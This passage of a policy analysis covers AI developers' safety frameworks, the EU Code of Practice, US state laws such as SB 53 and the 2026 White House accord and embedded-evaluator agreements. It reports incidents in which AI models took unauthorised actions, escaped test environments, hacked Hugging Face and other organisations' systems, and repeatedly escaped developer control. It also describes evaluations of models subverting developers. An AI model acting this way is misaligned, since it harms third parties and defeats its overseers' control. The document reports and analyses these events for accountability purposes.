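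Using the clause would also have required Anthropic to publicly acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and to lobby for regulation. By revising the policy, the company avoided having to do this during a crisis. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause, and admits that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because he expected little public reaction, which would have taught other companies that such promises were easy to discard.

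The clause is an even weaker answer to the complaint about the impression Anthropic gave. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the idea that it had bound itself. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. He says this showed "pretty poor judgement" and counts himself among those at fault. When asked, he also said the policy had played some role in helping Anthropic recruit people worried about AI.

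Anthropic therefore followed its policy as written, since the policy allowed revisions, but disappointed an expectation that its own staff had encouraged. The misunderstanding also helped Anthropic, because a policy that people believed was binding was better for recruiting and for answering critics than one that was prominently open to revision. Nobody has shown that Anthropic planned this, and the employees who overstated the commitment may well have believed what they said. But a company that benefits from a misunderstanding has little reason to correct it, and GovAI notes that Anthropic didn't.

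### Pausing without a promise

The implied promise never made Anthropic pause while it was in force, but the company paused twice after dropping it. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by its model Claude Mythos 5. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

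These pauses support Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. They also fit his prediction that no company would pause for long because of a policy like this one, since the policy didn't require the November delay. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. But it came less than two weeks after critics publicly called Anthropic unsafe, so concern for the company's reputation may have contributed.

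Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay is short, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. Investors may have liked the delay, or may have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic has said it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be a more expensive test of its caution.

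## The EU Code of Practice and American state laws: committing when regulation is near

Anthropic could drop its implied promise to pause because no law had required it. Companies have less freedom with the rest of their frameworks, because the European Union and three American states now require the largest developers to have a framework. These companies still choose how to meet their legal duties and how much to promise beyond them.

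### How a voluntary code works under a compulsory law

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

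The Act describes these duties briefly, so a company may not know what would satisfy a regulator. The EU published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to fill in the details. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties and must prove compliance in some other way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The code works somewhat like a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a recognised standard, although the Commission can still investigate companies that sign.

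The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments and applies only to the most advanced models. A signatory writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, it defines measurable tiers of risk, decides in advance which tiers are acceptable, and tests its models against them. It also sends the AI Office a safety report on each new model and reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

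Two of the requirements go beyond what most companies had promised on their own. Signatories must let qualified outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for evaluators and found none. They must also stop developing or selling a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, but each company writes its own definition of "acceptable", as companies did under the Seoul pledge. The AI Office can question that definition, which nobody had the authority to do under the pledge.

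The duties began a year before anyone could enforce them:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | the duties begin to apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | the Commission can investigate providers and fine them |
| 2 August 2027 | the rules become enforceable for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some uses in hiring, until December 2027 or later. That delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

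The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

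The AI Office has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Still, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

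### Why most companies signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the others, such as the Italian internet provider Fastweb, are not known for frontier models, so the safety chapter probably requires nothing of them.

Anthropic said it signed because the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported. OpenAI presented its signature as part of a plan to expand in Europe. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the company would sign, but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow down European AI, especially if they departed from EU copyright law or exposed trade secrets. Since Google signed despite these concerns, it probably expected a practical benefit from signing.

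Signing helps these companies sell access to their models to European banks, manufacturers and public bodies, whose lawyers want to know that the supplier is complying with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had already published safety frameworks, so they had done part of the work. They may believe in the code, as they say they do, but they would have had good reasons to sign even if they didn't.

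A company can try to delay a law and prepare for it in the same month, as Mistral did in July 2025. Early that month, its chief executive joined the heads of dozens of European companies in an open letter asking the EU to postpone important parts of the AI Act for two years. The EU refused, and Mistral signed the code. If the letter was an attempt to put off regulation, signing the code was a sensible response once that attempt had failed.

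### xAI's partial signature and Meta's refusal

xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It announced that it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". This fits its business. The company trains its Grok models on large amounts of text from the internet, so a stricter copyright policy could cost it training data. It had already drafted a safety framework for the Seoul pledge, and Elon Musk, its founder, had warned about dangerous AI for years and had supported a Californian safety bill in 2024 that many of his competitors opposed.

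Having signed only part of the code, xAI must still show that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, but it gave up the easier way of doing so. Its choice is evidence that it expected the burden of the copyright chapter to outweigh the benefit of legal certainty, and the burden of the safety chapter not to. Given xAI's record on the Seoul pledge, the choice isn't strong evidence that it cares about safety.

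Meta refused to sign any of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint has some merit. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, while the code adds details such as tiers of risk and a preference for outside evaluators. But the code's chairs, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, describe the safety chapter as "a way of complying" with one subset of the Act's duties, so Meta can comply in another way if it finds the chapter too demanding.

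The first complaint is odder, because most companies signed the code to get more legal certainty. Meta may have meant that signing would give the Commission a long list of promises to check, some of them vague. It had reason to be wary because it had paid or contested several large European fines over privacy and competition.

Meta may also have refused to sign because of its business. It earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it has fewer corporate customers who would ask whether its models comply. In 2025 it also let anyone download its best models. A company that does this can't monitor how people use a model afterwards or take it back, which makes the code's rules on monitoring and withdrawal hard to follow. But Mistral releases many of its models the same way and still signed the code, so open models alone don't explain Meta's refusal.

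Meta's refusal is useful evidence because every company faced the same Act. If Meta had objected only to the copyright chapter, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Either it also objected to the safety chapter or it wanted to make a political point by rejecting the whole code while the American government was attacking European technology rules, and the evidence doesn't show which. The refusal does count against the idea that Meta signed the White House and Seoul pledges to prepare for regulation, since the company declined the most convenient preparation when regulation came.

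It is harder to know how not signing has affected Meta's safeguards. The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, and that the AI Office has held technical discussions with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess risk. Meta has to satisfy the same office without a shared text to refer to, and may have to answer more questions than the companies that signed.

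### Who shaped the text

The Commission appointed independent experts from universities, companies and policy institutes to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part. It also invited the providers of general-purpose models to separate workshops with the chairs, because the code would govern them. In *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that these workshops gave large technology companies much better access than publishers, small businesses and civil society had, and that the companies used it to weaken the rules.

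The drafts changed in ways that companies would have liked. Earlier versions included plans for numerical indicators to judge whether a signatory had met each commitment. The third draft, in March 2025, replaced the indicators with reporting and stated that readers should not expect them in the final version. It also moved large-scale discrimination from the dangers that every signatory must consider to a list of additional ones. The number of commitments for providers of the most advanced models fell from 16 in that draft to ten in the final code, partly because the drafters merged some.

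These changes are consistent with capture, but they don't prove it. Other participants also wanted a shorter and clearer code, and a numerical indicator might be premature because an AI model's danger is hard to measure. Stronger evidence would be a company's written request for a change, followed soon afterwards by a draft that adopted it over the objections of others.

The companies' frameworks influenced the rules at least as much as their lobbyists did. GovAI says these frameworks were a foundation for the European rules and the California and New York laws, and Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes. The code's basic procedure of setting thresholds, testing against them and adding safeguards comes from documents that companies wrote for themselves. Critics can reasonably object that the companies defined what a safety framework was before any legislator did.

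The usual reply is that basing laws on tested practice makes them workable. Legislators who invent a safeguard may require something impossible, while one that a company has operated for a year is known to be possible. But regulators can also copy lax standards, as they did in the American oil industry. The European drafters mostly avoided this by keeping control of the text and asking for more than companies were already doing. For example, the code requires companies to define how much risk they will accept, and Stelling and colleagues found that every published framework was weak on this point.

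Companies kept some influence after the code was drafted. The AI Office chairs a joint taskforce with the signatories to work out how to apply the code consistently. The taskforce gives regulators practical knowledge, and it gives signatories a regular chance to argue for easier readings of the rules. Meta doesn't have that chance because it refused to sign.

### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

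California considered a much stricter law before it adopted its present one. The bill, SB 1047, would have banned the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee frontier models, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but said its rules should rest on an analysis of what AI systems can do.

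The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, which asks less of companies. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on the models they release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also legally protects employees who report dangers. The full set of duties applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

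*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Ziosi and a dozen others, defends this approach. Legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early, or acting too late if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards while requiring them to provide evidence that will help the state write better rules later. The report accepts that California will need to strengthen its arrangements for testing models and ensure that the government gets enough information about incidents. Its contributors' varied roles in the field are both a strength and a reason for caution. One has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the state office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Ziosi was a vice-chair for the European safety chapter.

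Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, saying that it would formalise what Anthropic and other frontier developers already did. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would say the same, but the law added little to those costs. Most of the rivals it covers already had frameworks too, and it exempts the smaller companies that would have found it hardest to comply.

OpenAI resisted SB 53. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signing the voluntary European code would then have exempted a developer from California's rules. OpenAI said this would avoid duplicate rules, which is a reasonable aim for a company that faces several regulators, but it would also have spared OpenAI enforcement by a second government. Meta paid for a new political fund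 in California that summer to support candidates friendly to AI companies, though it called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

New York and Illinois followed California's example. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

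New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text closer to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version while asking for a federal law. Meanwhile, a political fund that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supports with his own money chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. Although Brockman's money isn't OpenAI's, the fund's choice may still discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

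Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. In California, a company must say in its framework how it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any. Illinois therefore goes furthest in addressing the shared weakness of earlier voluntary programmes, which let companies grade themselves.

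### How a company can break its own rules

SB 53 makes a company answerable for its own promises. The company must follow the framework it has published and must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or whether it is following its framework. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances doesn't count as a violation. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

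The law sets few requirements for how strict a framework must be. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company can also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A strict promise therefore creates more legal risk than a lax one, and a company can avoid a violation by openly lowering its standard before it releases a model that would have broken it.

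The first public accusation came within six weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

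OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes for one and on the judgement of its own experts.

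OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company explained the wording as it released the model, when the stricter reading would have delayed the release. The Midas Project sensibly argued that a company which finds its rules unclear should clarify them beforehand. Under SB 53, a court might have to decide what a company meant by one sentence, whereas the same dispute over a voluntary policy would have ended in public criticism.

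The second complaint concerned a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four dangers the code covers. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them. It instead published results under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

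OpenAI says that it is confident it complied, and that the newer document only explains how its existing practices match particular regulations. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so the older results can't fill that gap. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, but outsiders would still be unable to check, a few months after its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. If California treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

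California doesn't appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 for either complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office did act on the Hugging Face attack, serving OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and suing the company on 16 November.

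The title page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesman told Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, that the suit appeared to single out his company over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab".

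The state is using general law against a company's safety statements, much as the FTC could, so calling a document voluntary gives a company limited protection.

OpenAI's view of regulation also changed after the attack. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that only wanted to forestall regulation wouldn't ask for a stricter law. But OpenAI was already in trouble with the state when it asked, and it may have expected stricter rules anyway and preferred to help write them. Barmann notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also support a comprehensive federal bill, which Congress hasn't passed.

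### Separate documents for law and for ambition

Anthropic separated its legal duties from its voluntary policy before OpenAI did. In December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it meets that law and other regulations. It said the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that differed from the law. It rewrote that policy two months later.

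A legal document and a voluntary one can cover different dangers:

| Company | Dangers in its voluntary policy | Dangers in its legal document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
| OpenAI (2025 version of its voluntary policy) | biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

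In both cases the legal document covers dangers that the company had left out of its voluntary policy or later removed from it. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the main categories of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but a year later it included a similar danger, "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote for regulators. In February 2026 Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its voluntary policy, along with references to cyberattacks, though its compliance framework covered them. GovAI says that Anthropic gave no explanation, and suggests that the company may have decided these dangers were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

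OpenAI's four categories are the same as the four risks that are compulsory under the European code, which is hard to explain except by the code's influence. The company was also preparing for European enforcement. Two days before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI explained how its practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

Companies have a legitimate reason to separate the documents. A compliance document has to be accurate and stable, while a voluntary policy can describe goals that a company isn't sure of reaching. If an ambitious statement could lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer would delete it. The goals in Anthropic's roadmap, for instance, are not binding, and the company says that by publishing them it discloses much more than existing laws require.

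The separation can also protect a company that breaks its own promises. The Midas Project based its February complaint on the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had no separate legal document then. By September it was relying on the new one. If regulators accept that only the newer document counts, OpenAI can depart from its Preparedness Framework without breaking SB 53's requirement that a company follow its framework. The ban on misleading statements would still apply, because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk. A court would have to settle how much protection the separation gives.

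### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

A simple calculation shows why it might. Suppose that a firm promise is worth 5 to a company in goodwill, and that the company sees a 10 percent chance of having to break it. A vaguer promise is worth only 3, but the chance of breaking it is 2 percent. If a broken promise costs 20 in embarrassment, the firm promise is the better choice. If the law raises that cost to 60, the vaguer one is:

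| | Firm promise | Vaguer promise |
|---|---|---|
| Embarrassment only (cost of 20) | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 − 0.4 = 2.6 |
| Embarrassment and legal trouble (cost of 60) | 5 − 6 = −1 | 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 |

SB 53's fines are too small to have this effect alone. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the leading developers it is trivial. The European maximum is at least fifteen times larger as a share of revenue. Investigations, subpoenas and lawsuits also cost more than the Californian fine, and a company can't easily estimate those costs in advance.

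The timing of the revisions gives the theory only partial support. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, which fits the theory. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before SB 53 had its final form, and companies had begun loosening their policies even earlier. Anthropic relaxed its testing rules and widened its competitor clause in October 2024, soon after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law. Competition explains these earlier changes better than legal risk does, and it could explain the 2026 rewrite too.

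Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all weakened or dropped a pledge to pause unilaterally, yet all three signed the EU code, which lets them continue with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This further complicates the theory that they mainly feared enforceable promises, since they would then have avoided the code, which is backed by much larger fines. They may have found the code's duty easier to accept because they define what is acceptable, or because they expected the AI Office to enforce it leniently.

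In some respects the laws have made companies promise more. Mistral had to give regulators a safety framework after ignoring the Seoul deadline, and OpenAI committed to assessing two dangers that its voluntary policy didn't cover. GovAI points out that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain much the same information as the company is expected to give California every quarter and the AI Office for each model. The law doesn't fully require Anthropic to publish these reports, but they are less voluntary than they first appear.

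So the laws seem to have widened what companies cover and got them to produce the required documents. They haven't preserved the most demanding promises, which companies were already abandoning. SB 53 may make such promises rarer, because a company that has watched OpenAI argue over one ambiguous sentence will probably write its next framework more carefully. It could do that by writing clearer rules or rules that commit it to less, and California law allows both.

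## The pledges of September 2026: outside evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which no American law yet required of frontier developers. OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that committed them to less than the earlier promises did.

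### From the incidents to the accord

Over the summer, several developers admitted that their models had got out of test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as incidents that OpenAI and Meta disclosed. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. These incidents all happened during testing, so a safety standard that applied only to released models wouldn't have covered them.

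The companies' own staff were worried too, and not only about hacking. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement addressed to the American government. They feared that AI would soon automate AI research, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, because each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for slowing down before the government got involved.

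| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | employees publish their letter; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes an industry standards body |
| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators; Sam Altman of OpenAI promises the same |
| 15 September | Politico reports that OpenAI supports a bill to make such evaluators compulsory |
| 18 September | more than 100 researchers and practitioners publish minimum conditions for embedded evaluators |
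| 29 September | six companies sign the White House accord |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| November | Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators |

### What Amodei promised alone

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had described political institutions as very slow. By September, he thought that the companies had to change their own pace as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he took the Hugging Face attack as a warning, although nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. Much like chemical executives after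 Bhopal, he concluded that every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

Amodei proposed three steps but committed to only one, as the blogger Vonk (2026) noted the same day in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*. Under that commitment, Anthropic would give a team of embedded evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, including, in Vonk's description, a desk, an access badge and a laptop. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend. They would examine the training process as well as the finished model.

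The other two steps depend on cooperation with others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

Anthropic had divided its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same way in February. It commits unilaterally to what it can sustain alone, and makes the harder part, slowing down, depend on others. Admitting evaluators takes some staff time and reduces secrecy, but it doesn't by itself delay a product. It could also make a slowdown possible, because a company won't slow down on a rival's word, and evaluators inside both companies could tell each whether the other was keeping its side of an agreement.

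Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors there sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors are in a much stronger position than METR would be, because they work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. Evaluators invited by a company can only report what they find, and they lose their access if the company changes its mind.

By the Monday after Amodei's Saturday essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of rival companies had joined his call. Altman and Elon Musk reacted favourably, and the evaluators' letter of 18 September also cites posts by Hassabis and by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. These responses fit a race to the top, but the incidents had given all these companies the same reason to look responsible, and a social media post requires almost nothing of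 them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He also pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Whether a slowdown would help the leading company depends on its form. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If a rule halves everyone's rate of progress, the rival needs six months to reach Anthropic's current position, so Anthropic's lead in time doubles. If the rule instead sets a ceiling that nobody may pass until safeguards are ready, the rival catches up while Anthropic waits. Amodei's second step mentions limits on the rate of progress, and he says that coordination would let companies do the safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Karpf's suspicion of that step is therefore reasonable,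 but it is less convincing when applied to embedded evaluators, which Anthropic accepted before anyone else had to.

### The accord, layer by layer

President Donald Trump signed the accord with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft didn't sign, despite Nadella's support for evaluators. The accord is one page long, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of it. In the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of controls and audits.

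The innermost layer is a set of internal controls. Each company must track its models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies must also "ensure that their models do not hack" or enter technical systems in unintended ways. This is a firm promise about an outcome, which a cautious lawyer would normally remove. At least three of the six signatories had recently had incidents that would seem to breach it. The promise on monitoring is much weaker, because it sets no capability level at which safeguards become necessary, and a company can monitor a danger without reducing it. All six signatories had accepted a stricter rule in the Seoul pledge, with thresholds and a duty to stop.

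Each company must also "empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work and any problems get fixed. Banks ordinarily separate the people who run a control from those who check it. Whether this separation helps depends on what the checkers can do when managers disagree with them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Managers could ignore a checking team in the same way if it can't delay a launch.

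The outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore confirm that a filter blocks everything it was designed to block without asking whether the design was good enough. The chemical industry's auditors also examined systems rather than results, and they made little measurable difference. The company chooses its auditor, and the clause in the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

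An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, so the auditor has someone other than management to report to. The committee must also see that problems are fixed. This could matter a good deal at a company whose directors are willing to overrule its chief executive. It probably matters less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, or at xAI's owner, SpaceX, which Musk controls, because either man can replace directors who displease him.

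The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies commit to them regardless. It sets no deadline for any layer, names no enforcer and provides no penalty.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump, when asked about misuse of the models, said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. He did not name the FTC, the agency with the clearest power to act against a company that breaks a public promise. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the force also includes the vice president and the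 treasury secretary. The accord gives the force no part in checking the companies.

### What became of the promise on evaluators

Six days after Altman's promise, and before anyone had agreed terms for such work at OpenAI, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make embedded evaluators credible. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Some other signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which stand to gain if companies hire more evaluators. But these signatories signed in a personal capacity, and several of the letter's conditions would restrict how those organisations earn money.

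OpenAI reached its first agreements on 16 November, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers;
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models;
- METR;
- Transluce, whose chief executive had signed the letter.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, which can be set against the letter's conditions:

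| The letter's condition | OpenAI's first agreements |
|---|---|
| evaluators with no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on their findings | four outside organisations, though Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| several organisations covering a range of important risks | several organisations, but all of them concentrate at first on alignment and safeguards |
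| public findings, with redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons | two public reports from Apollo; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering report | a first assignment of four months for Apollo |
| the same access as the company's highly privileged employees | "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment |

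The agreements still allow serious work. Apollo's team of six will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that models don't do so in demanding tests, that they haven't tried to when used inside OpenAI, and that the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. OpenAI will give Apollo some unreleased models, relevant training data and records of flagged behaviour. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access the two sides have agreed.

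The terms on conversations with staff are the most restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken and may speak more freely if nobody will quote them. But it lets OpenAI block publication of evidence that exists only in people's memories. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers should at least be able to see where something is missing.

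An assessor on a four-month assignment has a reason to be tactful if it hopes to be invited back, even if nobody asks it to be. But according to a report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Mowshowitz still thinks its role looks like contract work.

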